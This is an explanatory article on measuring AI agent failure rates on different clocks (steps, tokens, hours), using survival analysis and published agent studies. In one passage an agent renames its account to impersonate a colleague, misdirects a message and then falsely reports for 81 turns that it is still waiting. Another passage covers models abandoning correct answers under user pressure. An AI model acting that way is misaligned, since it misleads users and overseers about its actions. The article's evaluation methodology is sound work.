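# Choosing the time scale for AI agent failure rates: steps, tokens, simulated days or wall-clock time

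## What a hazard rate is, and how it changes with the clock

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools and acting over many steps. It may search files, edit code, send messages and check results for hours before it returns a result. Longer work leaves more room for something to go wrong, so people who test agents want to know how fast the risk builds up as well as how often an agent fails overall. They therefore need a failure rate, whose denominator could be the number of actions the agent takes, the amount of text it processes, the days that pass in a simulated world, the time a skilled person would need for the same work, or elapsed hours.

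Two agents can swap places in a safety ranking when the denominator of the failure rate changes, even if neither behaves differently. A risk that is constant per action can appear to fall per hour. Engineers face the same problem with machines. An aircraft's time to failure can be measured in years, flight hours or landings, and Duchesne (1999), in *Multiple Time Scales in Survival Analysis*, uses it as a standard example of something with no single obvious measure. Duchesne and Lawless (2000), in *Alternative time scales and failure time models*, ask what would make such a measure a good one. Statisticians call such a measure a time scale, for which a shorter word is "clock".

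### One run, several counters

The scaffold is the software around the model that runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages what the model reads. A step is one pass through the loop, usually one call to the model and the tool call the model makes in response. Tokens are the units of text that models read and write, each roughly a short word or part of one.

At every step, the scaffold sends the model the context, which holds the instructions and the history of the run so far. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a description of the company's coding agent, explains that this input grows with the conversation and that every model has a context window, a limit on input and output tokens combined. An agent can use up the window by making hundreds of tool calls in one turn of a conversation. Context fill is the amount of text in the context at a given moment. When it gets close to the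 limit, a scaffold may reduce it by summarizing or deleting older material, which is called compaction.

A single run therefore has several counters, and their totals can differ widely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Instead it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the renamed account and the misdirected message were the only changes it made to anything outside the agent. The run is long when measured in actions, but about as short as a run can be when measured in external changes. All the damage was done by the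 second external change, after which that count stayed at two while steps, tokens and minutes kept accumulating.

Wang and colleagues conclude that no single step count defines a long task. They contrast Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens but each decision is simple, with RE-Bench, which sets wall-clock limits of up to eight hours.

Duchesne defines a time scale as a function of real time and the history of use that does not decrease as real time passes. Steps taken, tokens processed, simulated days and real hours all meet this definition, so any of them can serve as the clock. Context fill does not meet it, because compaction lowers it. Context fill describes the state a run is in, and using it in an analysis requires a different method from the one below.

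### Hazard, survival and exposure

To measure a time to failure, we first have to decide which event counts as the failure, which is harder for an agent than for a light bulb. Wang and colleagues separate a fault (the candidate cause), an error (a deviation in the state of the run) and a failure (a breach of what the agent was supposed to deliver). In 95 failed runs, the earliest fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between that fault and the visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. But dating the failure to the first wrong decision instead of the wrong final answer would clearly give a much earlier time on every clock.

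The event should also be one that can happen only once per run. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, reserves the term "hazard rate" for the first failure of things that nobody repairs, and uses a separate quantity, the repair rate, for systems that fail, get fixed and carry on. Agents often make a mistake and recover from it, so the event should be something like "the run's first unauthorised deletion" or "the run ends without a correct result" rather than "an error occurs".

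With the event fixed, let t be the reading of the chosen clock. The hazard rate h(t) is the chance of failing in the next small unit of the clock, given no failure so far, divided by the size of that unit:

h(t) = P(failure between t and t + Δ, given no failure before t) / Δ, for very small Δ.

NIST compares a hazard rate to a speedometer reading. A reading of 45 miles per hour describes one instant, and the next may differ. The hazard rate applies only to runs that have not yet failed. Because it is a rate rather than a probability, it can exceed one. A hazard rate of 6 per hour means that a run still going has about one chance in ten of failing in the next minute.

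Adding up the hazard rate from the start of the run gives the cumulative hazard, H(t), which is the area under the curve of h from 0 to t. The probability that the run has not yet failed at reading t is then

S(t) = e^(−H(t)),

and a plot of S against the clock is the survival curve. If the hazard is constant at h, the cumulative hazard is simply h × t and the average time to failure is 1/h. Take an invented agent with a constant hazard of 0.05 per hour. After ten hours its cumulative hazard is 0.5, and 61% of its runs are still free of failure.

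Steps come in whole numbers, so on a step clock the hazard at each step is an ordinary probability. The chance of surviving is found by taking one minus the chance of failing at each step so far and multiplying the results together. Wang and colleagues give a familiar example: an agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, has less than an even chance of getting through 69 steps without an error. The exponential formula gives almost the same answer (e^(−0.69) is 0.50), as it does whenever the risk per step is small. The examples below use the exponential form.

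The estimate of a constant hazard is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the total number of clock units during which an agent could have failed. Ten runs of 20 hours each contribute 200 hours of exposure, and four failures in that time would give a hazard of 0.02 per hour. When the hazard may vary, the same division works within short intervals. For a product in its thirteenth month of life, for example, NIST divides the number of units that fail in that month by the exposure, which is the number of units that entered the month times its 720 hours.

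Most tests stop before every run has failed. A run that ends before any failure is seen is called censored. It still provides evidence about the time to failure, though "only a lower bound", as the textbook chapter *Probability Models in Survival Analysis* puts it. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports 84,540 trials of a game modelled on the marshmallow test for children, in which an agent must decline a small reward at each of 20 steps to earn a larger one. The agent gave in during 14,025 runs. The others, more than four in five, reached step 20 and count as censored there. Total exposure was between about 1.41 and 1.69 million steps, depending on when the failures occurred, so the average hazard was between 0.008 and 0.010 per step. Discarding the censored runs would keep all the failures but at most 280,500 steps of exposure, giving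 an estimate of 0.05 per step or more, which is at least five times too high.

Whether a run that hits a limit is censored or failed depends on how the event is defined, and the choice of clock also matters. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test in which agents repair broken computer services, gives each run both a time budget and a step budget. One of the two ran out in 325 of 3,000 runs. The agent had repaired the system in 8 of these, and the other 317 count among the test's 1,948 failures. That is reasonable if the event is "no repair in the time available". If the event is "the agent does something wrong", any of these runs in which nothing had gone wrong by then would be censored. For one model, Muse Spark 1.3, over a third of the failures were runs that never reached a declared result, which *Incident-Arena* attributes to slow service from the model's provider. A slow provider uses up minutes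 without using up steps, so part of that model's failure rate is due to the provider rather than the model.

The standard methods for censored data also assume that whether a run is cut off is unrelated to how close it was to failing. This holds when runs are stopped at a fixed cap on the clock used to measure the hazard rate, but it is doubtful when the runs that use up their budget are the ones that were already going badly.

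Precision depends mostly on how many failures a test observes. NIST points out that 5 failures among 10 units give more information about the rate than 2 failures among 1,000. Agents that rarely fail therefore need long tests, which explains much of the interest in converting rates from one clock to another. If a test can fit weeks of exposure into an afternoon, testers don't have to wait weeks of real time.

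### The conversion rule

Suppose t counts real hours and u counts something else, say steps, and that at a given moment the run is taking du/dt steps per hour. During a very short stretch of real time dt, the step clock advances by du = (du/dt) × dt. The chance that the run fails during this stretch is a fact about the run. It does not depend on whether somebody describes the stretch in hours or in steps, so both descriptions have to give the same number:

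h_t × dt = h_u × du.

Dividing both sides by du gives the rule for changing clocks:

h_u = h_t / (du/dt), or the other way round, h_t = h_u × (du/dt).

The hazard per step is the hazard per hour divided by the number of steps per hour, because failures per hour divided by steps per hour gives failures per step. Duchesne derives the same relation for any smooth time scale, in which the hazard in real time equals the hazard on that scale times the speed at which the scale advances.

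Adding up both sides from the start of the run shows that the cumulative hazard and the probability of survival are the same on either clock at matching readings. Changing the clock rescales the horizontal axis of a run's survival curve, unevenly if the speed varies, but does not change the curve's height at matching readings.

In a NIST example, a fuel pump's hazard rises with use, and its cumulative hazard after x hours is (x/8,000)^1.5. A typical owner runs the pump for 800 hours a year, or 4,000 hours in five years, by which time about 30% of pumps fail. If an owner runs the same pump for 1,600 hours a year, it reaches 8,000 hours in five years, and the formula gives 63%. The second pump looks much worse per year of ownership, although both pumps have the same hazard per hour of use at any given number of hours.

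Accelerated tests, in which engineers run a product at high temperature or under heavy use to make it fail sooner, rely on the same rule with a constant speed. If a product takes AF times as long to fail in normal use as under stress, where AF is the acceleration factor, then its hazard in normal use at time t is 1/AF times its hazard under stress at time t/AF. NIST warns that each way of failing has its own acceleration factor, so a single factor is unlikely to fit more than one of them. This warning applies well to agents too.

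The rule works only while the clock is moving. When an agent waits overnight for a computation to finish, du/dt is zero on the step clock, so the rule would require dividing by zero. Any failure during the wait, such as an expired login, is recorded at the same step count. That single point then carries a probability of failure that can't be expressed as a rate. Duchesne allows for such points, but an analyst who looks only at hazard per step will see one unusually risky step with no explanation for it.

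Even a correctly converted rate can be hard to interpret. Duchesne's framework assumes that the pattern of use is settled independently of the failure, as with a car whose owner drives the same distance to work whether or not the gearbox is about to break. But the length of an agent's run often depends on its errors, since repeated failures "can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty", as Wang and colleagues put it. A high step count may then be a symptom of a run that has already gone wrong. The hazard per step still describes the data correctly, but we can't infer from it that forbidding the extra steps would have removed the risk.

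### A ranking that reverses

Two invented agents, A and B, have constant hazards. A fails at a rate of 0.002 per step and takes 60 steps an hour. B fails at a rate of 0.004 per step and takes 20 steps an hour. By the conversion rule, A's hazard is 0.002 × 60 = 0.12 per hour and B's is 0.004 × 20 = 0.08 per hour.

| Invented example | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per step | 0.002 | 0.004 |
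| Steps per hour | 60 | 20 |
| Failures per hour | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Chance of getting through 500 steps | 37% | 14% |
| Chance of getting through 10 hours | 30% | 45% |

A is safer per step and B is safer per hour, and both figures are correct. Somebody with a 500-step job should prefer A, which will finish in a little over eight hours if it survives, while B needs 25. Somebody who wants an agent on duty for a ten-hour shift, and doesn't mind how much it gets done, should prefer B. B is safer per hour partly because it does less, taking 200 steps in the shift compared with A's 600.

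B's hazard per step is twice A's, but A runs three times as fast. The ranking reverses when measured per hour because the ratio of speeds is larger than the ratio of hazards. If A ran at 40 steps an hour, the two would tie at 0.08 per hour, and below that speed A would be the safer agent on both clocks. A faster server or a slower tool can therefore reverse a per-hour comparison without changing either agent's decisions.

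Changing the clock can also change which of two runs failed first, although it can't reverse the order of events within a run, because no clock goes backwards. Suppose one run of A fails at step 300, after 5 hours, and one run of B fails at step 200, after 10 hours. B failed first in steps, but A failed first in hours. Any statistic that depends on the order of failures across runs, including the usual tests for a difference between two survival curves, can therefore change with the clock.

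Ye, Hong and Xie (2013), in *How do heterogeneities in operating environments affect field failure predictions*, quote figures from 1991 on washer-dryers under warranty. Among owners who did one to four loads of laundry a week, 14% of machines led to a claim, compared with 25% among owners who did more than eight. The heavily used machines did worse per year of ownership, but slightly better per load, provided that both groups had owned their machines for equally long. The percentages correspond to cumulative hazards of 0.15 and 0.29, a ratio of 1.9, while the heavy users did more than twice as many loads.

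### How speed changes the shape of the hazard

So far every speed has been constant, and a constant speed only multiplies the hazard by a fixed number. When speeds vary, the shape of the hazard over a run also changes.

Suppose agent A, our invented example, slows down during a ten-hour run. It takes 60 steps an hour for the first five hours, then only 30 because its tools respond more slowly. Its hazard per step stays at 0.002, so its hazard per hour falls from 0.12 to 0.06. A step in the eighth hour is exactly as risky as a step in the first, but a plot against real time would show the risk halving in the middle of the run. A reader could wrongly conclude that the agent had settled in, or that runs are safe once they get past a difficult opening. The cumulative hazard must be the same on both clocks. Ten hours contain 300 + 150 = 450 steps, so it is 0.9 whether added up by steps or by hours,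 and 41% of runs survive. If the agent sped up instead, its hourly hazard would rise for reasons unrelated to its decisions.

A subtler distortion appears when each run keeps a steady pace but the pace differs between runs. Suppose 1,000 runs all have a hazard of 0.01 per step, and half take 100 steps an hour while half take 10. Each fast run has a constant hazard of 1.0 per hour, and each slow run 0.1. The pooled hourly hazard is the average of the two, weighted by how many runs of each kind are still going.

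| Hours elapsed | Fast runs left | Slow runs left | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 184 | 452 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 68 | 409 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 25 | 370 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 3 | 303 | 0.11 |

The pooled hazard falls from 0.55 per hour at the start to about 0.16 after three hours because the fast runs fail first, leaving a growing share of slow ones. No individual run becomes safer. On the step clock, the pooled hazard stays constant because all 1,000 runs have a hazard of 0.01 at every step. Recording each run's own counters and converting run by run before pooling avoids the misleading decline. Converting the pooled curve with an average speed does not work, because the average speed of the surviving runs keeps changing.

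*Alternative time scales for systems with random usage* (Finkelstein, 2004) shows that even a failure rate that rises sharply under fixed usage can decrease when usage is random. An agent that gets more dangerous with every step could therefore appear to get safer on an hourly plot that mixes fast and slow runs.

Ye and colleagues work out what shapes the pooled hazard can take in a particular model. Each unit's hazard in the field is its laboratory hazard multiplied by a hidden factor for how hard its owner uses it. This factor varies between units according to a gamma distribution (a common bell-like curve with a long right tail). If the laboratory hazard is constant, the pooled field hazard falls steadily towards the level of the most gently used units, as the hazard in the table above falls towards 0.1. If the laboratory hazard rises, the field hazard may rise throughout, rise to a peak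 and then fall, or rise, fall and rise again. Their data come from an appliance with a turbine. The wear failures of ten units in a laboratory test fitted the standard Weibull curve well. The warranty records of 4,708 units in people's homes, with 93 wear failures, did not fit it, but the discrepancy disappeared once the model allowed for varied use. They also point out that a manufacturer who sees a high hazard early on may suspect defective parts when the cause is a minority of units used under harsh conditions.

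Differences in speed are only one source of this effect. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, finds it in tests of agents on tasks of varying difficulty, with time measured by how long a human would need. In several earlier analyses, researchers had fitted survival curves to such results and concluded that an agent's hazard falls during a task. Zhao proves that a whole family of these curves could equally come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, if that hazard differs between tasks. In a simulation of such tasks, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53, where 1 means a constant hazard and a lower value means a falling one. The pooled curve is compatible with hazards that fall, stay level or even rise within a task, and further evidence, such as repeated runs of the same task, is needed to begin to distinguish these cases. This is a strong reason to distrust any claim that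 agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on if it rests on one pooled curve.

Caps on the length of a run can produce the same illusion. Suppose the invented test with fast and slow runs stops every run at 100 steps. This is harmless on the step clock, because every run still going is stopped at the same point. In real time, the fast runs reach the cap after one hour and the slow runs after ten. Only slow runs remain from the second hour onwards, so the pooled hourly hazard drops abruptly from 0.36 to 0.10. The standard methods require censoring to be independent of risk, and here it is not, because the runs with the highest hourly hazard leave early. A limit set on one clock generally distorts hazards measured on another, so it helps to know which clock the test's designers used for the limit.

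### Comparability and extrapolation

People want two things from a clock. One is comparability, meaning that two runs with the same reading should be equally likely to have failed, regardless of their speed. In the example with fast and slow runs, the step clock meets this requirement perfectly and real time fails it badly. Statisticians have formal criteria and tests for this property.

Often no simple counter, such as steps or hours, gives a hazard rate that stays constant when the agent's speed changes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent can fail through a bad decision, at a rate of 0.001 per step, or through an expired login, at 0.05 per hour. At 50 steps an hour, its total hazard is 0.10 per hour, or 0.002 per step. At 10 steps an hour, it is 0.06 per hour, or 0.006 per step. Slowing the agent down triples the hazard per step but cuts the hazard per hour by 40%, because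 bad decisions depend on the number of steps and expired logins depend on the time elapsed. This is another form of NIST's warning about acceleration factors, and the remedy is also to count the two kinds of failure separately.

The other requirement is that a rate measured in a short test should carry over to a longer run, or to real operation, where users usually care about days and weeks. A clock that makes rates comparable does not guarantee this. In the example with 1,000 runs, the hazard per step is known exactly and is the same for every run, but forecasting how many runs survive ten hours also requires the mix of speeds. With half the runs fast and half slow, 18% survive. A forecaster who used the average starting speed of 55 steps an hour would predict 0.4%. One who ignored steps and assumed that the failure rate measured over the first hour (0.46 per hour) stayed constant would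 predict 1%. More generally, Duchesne writes that even with an ideal time scale, most applications that involve prediction also need the distribution of usage.

Failure rates on a given clock can also extrapolate well without being comparable across agents. If an operator runs one agent on a steady workload at a nearly constant pace, last month's failures per hour may predict next month's very well. That rate would be little help in judging a different agent on a faster server. A rate that is right for ranking two agents may likewise be wrong for planning a month of work with either of them.

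## Steps, turns and tool calls

The case for counting steps is that an agent can only act by taking them. It deletes a file, sends a message or misreads a search result during a step, so each step is a new chance to err. A failure rate per step also doesn't depend on hardware speed, unlike an hourly rate.

Steps also appear in the logs, and they fit the way people supervise agents. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. An operator who reviews an agent's work every ten steps needs to know how likely it is to fail within those ten steps.

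These reasons are good, and often sufficient, when the comparison is between models inside one scaffold. Problems arise when an analyst treats all steps as alike or compares step counts from different scaffolds.

### Multiplying the chances of success

In the simplest model, a task needs N steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, so

P(all N steps correct) = p^N.

The result falls below one half at step 7 if p is 90%, at step 69 if p is 99%, and at step 693 if p is 99.9%. Cutting the error rate per step by a factor of ten allows runs about ten times as long, so small gains in reliability per step can matter a lot for long tasks.

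The model assumes that every step has the same chance of error, that errors at different steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. None of these assumptions holds well for agents.

Differences in risk between steps matter little when summarizing past runs, but they can make forecasts inaccurate. Suppose a 50-step task has 49 routine steps, each with a 0.1% risk of failure, and one difficult step with a 30% risk. The agent succeeds 67% of the time. Based on that figure alone, the p^N model would predict a 44% success rate for a task twice as long. If the extra 50 steps are all routine, the true rate is 63%.

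Dependence between steps can make success rates higher or lower than the model predicts. If an agent makes an error at 1% of its steps, but only because one run in a hundred goes wrong at every step, then 99% of its 69-step runs contain no errors, where the model predicts 50%. At a given average error rate, correlation of this kind concentrates the errors in fewer runs and leaves more runs without any. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, instead expect it to make success fall faster than the model's p^N, because "a confused agent tends to stay confused". For that to happen, errors have to be more likely at later steps than at the early steps used to measure p.

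### When the risk depends on what came before

The general form drops the assumptions of equal and independent steps. If λ_t is the hazard at step t, the chance of getting through N steps is

S_N = (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) … (1 − λ_N).

This always holds, because it only multiplies conditional probabilities. Each λ_t is an average over all the runs still going at step t. An individual run has its own hazard, λ_t(H_{t−1}), where H_{t−1} is everything that has happened in that run before step t. The p^N model is the special case in which λ_t equals 1 − p at every step, whatever the history. The general form can't be used to predict anything until someone has estimated the hazards.

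There is fair evidence that an agent's earlier steps affect its chance of failing later. Wang and colleagues report that when GPT-4 edited code in a scaffold called SWE-agent, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. In repeated runs of a test called Toolathlon, with model and task held fixed, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray from the usual route if the previous call had strayed. The SWE-agent comparison is weaker evidence, since failed edits are more common on hard tasks and difficulty may explain part of the gap. Experiments that insert errors into an agent's history avoid this problem, and they also find lower accuracy afterwards.

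Failure rates also depend on how often an agent recovers from errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, while a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05 and returns to clean with probability r. After 100 steps, about one run in ten has avoided failure if the agent never recovers (r = 0), compared with about six in ten if r = 0.25.

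In the same example, the hazard rises even though the agent's tendencies never change. Every run starts clean, so none can fail at the first step. Without recovery, 22% of the surviving runs are contaminated after ten steps, and the hazard at the next step is 1.1%. After 100 steps, the hazard is 2.8%. The agent still makes new errors at the same rate, but a growing share of the surviving runs carry an old one. With r = 0.25, the hazard levels off at about 0.5%. In both cases, a tester who measured only the first few steps would underestimate the later risk.

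Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 of them, but no response completely removed the error from the agent's plans or beliefs. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief that had caused the problem. Because all of these runs failed, they overrepresent cases without recovery and can't be used to estimate r for agents in general.

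### What counts as one step

The size of a step varies between scaffolds because the designer decides how much the model can do in one pass through the loop. One scaffold may let the model run a single command per step, while another lets it write a script containing ten.

Suppose a task needs 40 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of ruining it. One scaffold has the agent perform one action per call, and a second has it perform two. A call in the second scaffold fails if either action fails, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%.

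| Invented example | Calls | Risk per call | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action per call | 40 | 1.00% | 67% |
| Two actions per call | 20 | 1.99% | 67% |
| All 40 actions in one call | 1 | 33% | 67% |

Merging the actions nearly doubles the hazard per step, but the agent makes the same decisions and completes the task equally often. A developer could halve a published failure rate per step by splitting every call in two. In practice, merging actions may also change the risk of each one, because the agent no longer sees the result of the first before it commits to the second. This effect can't be distinguished from the change in how steps are counted using the hazard per step alone.

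Sub-agents hide steps in a similar way. If a coordinating agent hands a job to a helper, the coordinator's log may show one call while the helper takes thirty steps. Parallel tool calls also make the step count ambiguous, since an agent that sends five searches at once has made one model call and five tool calls.

The number of steps also depends on the tools. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, built 1,106 tasks with tool problems that an agent can overcome, such as a service timing out or two sources disagreeing. The agent may have to retry, switch to another tool or cross-check an answer, and each of these adds steps. The same agent will therefore take more steps on the same task when a service is unreliable. Tian and colleagues found that failures depended less on how many tool calls an agent made than on whether it diagnosed the problem and recovered. Some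 of the extra steps let the agent recover, so it would be a mistake to treat each one as just another chance to fail.

Idle turns, by contrast, lower the number of failures per step. An agent that keeps checking whether a long computation has finished adds many steps to the exposure, but little can go wrong in them. The rate falls even though the agent is no more careful. Idle turns can make up most of a run, as they did in the one with the renamed "Alex Turner" account.

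The definition of a step can differ greatly even within one study. In most of Wang and colleagues' runs, which come from a public collection called Who&When, a step is a numbered message. In seven others it is a line in a raw log, so they don't compare distances between the two groups. Among the runs with numbered messages, the median distance from the original fault to the visible symptom was 18 steps in Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs specialised agents, and 5 in CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team. But Magentic-One's median run was also longer, at 33 messages compared with 9, and both distances come to a little over half of the median run. The difference may have more to do with how many messages each system produces than with how well it detects errors.

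Deciding at which step an error occurred is also a matter of judgement. In 59% of 88 runs, the language model that annotated them placed the original fault within one step of the "decisive mistake" chosen by human labellers. In 37 runs it chose an earlier step than the labellers did, by a median of three steps, which is a large difference in a run of nine messages. This is partly because the model was told to find the first fault, while the labellers were told to find the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

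Sometimes the agent doesn't take the last step. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the orchestrator, and in 25 of these the software then produced a final answer that no agent had given. Counting these runs as agent failures would mix the risk that the agent fails with the risk that the filter stops it. Who&When includes only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate a hazard per step or to compare failure rates between scaffolds.

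### Hazards measured over decisions and turns

Two studies avoid much of the definition problem by fixing in advance what happens at each step. The clearer case is the marshmallow game described earlier, where Bogdanov and colleagues count each of the 20 decisions as one step. An agent may ask itself up to three questions before each decision, but these don't count as steps.

Their statistical model gives every step its own baseline:

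log(h_i(t) / (1 − h_i(t))) = α_t + β·X_i.

Here h_i(t) is agent i's hazard at step t, α_t is the baseline for that step, and X_i describes the model and the conditions of the trial. Each α_t is estimated freely from the data, so the hazard can rise, fall or change irregularly from step to step. The coefficients β show how much each condition changes the odds of giving in.

The hazard fell sharply after the first step. On average across conditions, 6.2% of agents gave in at the first step, and the reported totals imply an average of about 0.7% per step over the remaining 19. Some of this fall probably comes from mixing different kinds of trial. Agents told to play a child had 8.65 times the odds of giving in at a given step as agents told to play an adult, and the most impulsive agents leave the game first. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the assigned personas, the early spike shrank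 and the hazard became flatter.

The eight models also had differently shaped hazards. GPT-4o-mini's stayed low almost throughout, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's was concentrated in the first few steps, and Llama 3.1 8B's peaked early and rose again after step 14. The regression doesn't capture these differences because it uses the same α_t for every model, so the odds for any two models can differ only by a constant factor. Saying that model A has twice the hazard of model B is a poor summary if A is worse early and better late. These are small or older models, so their hazard shapes are more useful as a reason to check the constant-factor assumption than as a guide to current agents.

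All eight models ran in the same loop with the same prompts, so the results allow a fair comparison between models but none between scaffolds. Scaffolds matter because what they count as a step can change which agents look safer. Questions didn't count as steps here, and requiring agents to use the question tool raised the odds of giving in by 10% per decision. If each question had counted as a step, the same agents would have had more exposure and might have looked safer than agents for whom questions were optional. The game also shows the agent a message at each step saying that a minute has passed ("Minute 1 of 20 has passed"), so the data can't separate the effect of making many decisions from the effect of being told that time is passing.

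*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studies conversations instead of tool use. A model first answers a question correctly. A scripted user then challenges the answer in up to eight follow-up messages, for example by appealing to expert opinion or by being rude. A step is one challenge and the model's reply, and the event is the first reply that abandons the correct answer. The data cover nine models and 36,951 turns. The study does not compare scaffolds.

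Li and colleagues fit two main kinds of survival model. In a Cox model, all conversations share a baseline hazard that can vary from turn to turn, and each characteristic of a conversation multiplies that hazard by the same factor at every turn. In an accelerated-failure-time model, each characteristic instead multiplies the time to failure, so a factor of 0.5 means that a conversation reaches any given probability of failure in half as many turns.

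The main finding is that turns are not equally risky. Failure became much more likely when the content of the user's message changed abruptly from one turn to the next. For GPT-4o, such a change multiplied the hazard by about 4.7 in the Cox model and cut the time to failure to about 0.15 of its usual length in the accelerated model. The effect also varied over the conversation, which breaks the Cox model's assumption of a constant factor. However, conversations with more total change tended to fail later. Li and colleagues interpret this as adaptation, but it could be partly an artefact in the accelerated models, which summarise each conversation as a whole, because a longer conversation has more turns over which to accumulate change. The Cox models are less exposed to this problem because they compare conversations at the same turn.

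The two kinds of model ranked conversations by risk about equally well. Given two conversations, the best accelerated models identified the one that would fail first 87.4% of the time, and the better Cox model 86.8%. Li and colleagues put more weight on the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, where the average squared error was about 0.18 for the accelerated models and 0.34 for the Cox models. Two results make that gap hard to trust and suggest that the scores depend partly on how the analysis treats the end of the conversation. The Cox models did worse than always predicting 50%, which would give an error of 0.25, and one accelerated model had an error of 0.000 at the last turn, although 52 of the 140 test conversations never failed. The evidence that the risk varies between turns is stronger than the evidence for one family of models over the other.

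### Counting the steps a task requires

Because an agent's mistakes can affect how many steps it takes, one alternative is to count the steps the task needs. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon, H*, as the smallest number of effective actions with which an ideal agent could complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an H* of 8, even if an agent takes 50 actions to do it. Retries and idle turns don't affect H*, but the available tools do. A combined "search and filter" button in the shop would lower it to 7. H* also describes the task rather than the run, so it can't measure how much exposure a particular agent has had.

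Their benchmark, HORIZON, starts with tasks that an agent can already do and makes them longer. It either inserts necessary intermediate steps, such as permission checks, or joins several tasks into one. The tasks involve websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted them in more than 3,100 runs. Zhao recommends varying the length of the same task, as HORIZON broadly does, to study how the hazard changes within a task.

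In the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest level to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew longer. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. If each level added one more independent subtask of equal difficulty, the p^N model would predict 86% for GPT-5-mini at the second level. The standard deviation across the three repetitions reached 23 percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap between 86% and 41%.

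One possible reason is that the longer task carries a new kind of risk as well as more of the old kind. In one recorded failure, the agent tried to grasp a second cube while its gripper still held the first, which can't happen in a task with a single cube.

Wang, Bai and colleagues found no breaking point common to all four domains. Success on the web tasks collapsed when they were lengthened only slightly, while success on the operating-system and database tasks held up for longer. They conclude that horizon "cannot be normalized by step count alone". The conclusion is plausible, but HORIZON is not a clean test of it, because its results plot success against the number of subtasks, and one more subtask adds more required actions in some domains than in others. The plots could in principle hide a common breaking point in H*. The web and operating-system tasks were also ones that GPT-5-mini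 had solved in a trial run. Some of those successes will have been lucky, which would exaggerate the first drop.

The scaffold changes with the domain too. The robot agent writes its entire plan in one output and never sees the result of a movement, so every robot task is a single step if steps are counted as model calls. The database system splits its work among three components, one of which runs the query and repairs it repeatedly if it fails. The differences between domains may therefore be partly due to the scaffolds, and HORIZON can't separate the two effects because it doesn't run the same tasks in different scaffolds.

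Khanal and colleagues compared a plain loop with a scaffold that adds memory. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks, three times in each setup, and completed 23,392 runs. For every model, the added memory either lowered the partial-credit score on long tasks or made no difference. They record each task's expected number of tool calls separately from the time a person would need, because the two can differ widely. But their main comparisons group tasks by human time, so we can't tell from the lower scores whether memory made failure more likely at each step or gave the agent more steps in which to fail.

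## Tokens processed

A single step can be a one-line command or several pages of reasoning followed by a long script. Counting tokens can reflect this difference, since the longer step uses far more of them. However, "tokens used" can mean any of three quantities, and in a long run the largest can be 200 times the smallest.

### Text written, text read and text sent again

During a run, the model writes its reasoning, its commands and its final answer. It also reads new text, such as the contents of a file or the output of a test. The scaffold sends the run's history with every call, so the model rereads all the earlier text at each step.

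Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured how much each of these contributes. They ran eight models on 500 real software bugs, four times each, in a scaffold called OpenHands that carries the full history forward unchanged. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they broke the usage down into the four categories that its provider prices separately:

- output, which the model writes
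- non-cached input, which the provider processes from scratch
- cache creation, which the provider stores for later calls
- cache reads, which are stored text that a later call reuses at a discount

Cache reads were the largest category of tokens at every stage of the work. They were also the largest part of the cost, although an output token costs roughly 80 times as much as a token read from the cache.

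Cache reads are therefore a fair measure of resent text. They undercount it if the cache expires, for example during a long wait, because the provider then reprocesses the old text and bills it as new.

The difference between the counts grows with the length of the run. In a hypothetical run of 100 steps, each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, of which the model writes 500 and reads the other 1,500.

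| Invented run of 100 steps | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Written by the model | 50,000 |
| New text read | 150,000 |
| Old text sent again | 9,900,000 |

If such runs averaged one failure each, the failure rate would be 20 per million tokens written but 0.1 per million tokens processed. Readers can learn little from a published rate per million tokens unless they know which tokens were counted.

### Why count tokens at all

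Providers charge by the token, so nearly every system records tokens, and an operator can often reconstruct an agent's exposure from old bills. A rate per token is also a guide to failures per dollar, but only a rough one, because different categories of token have very different prices. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' token spending, cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again.

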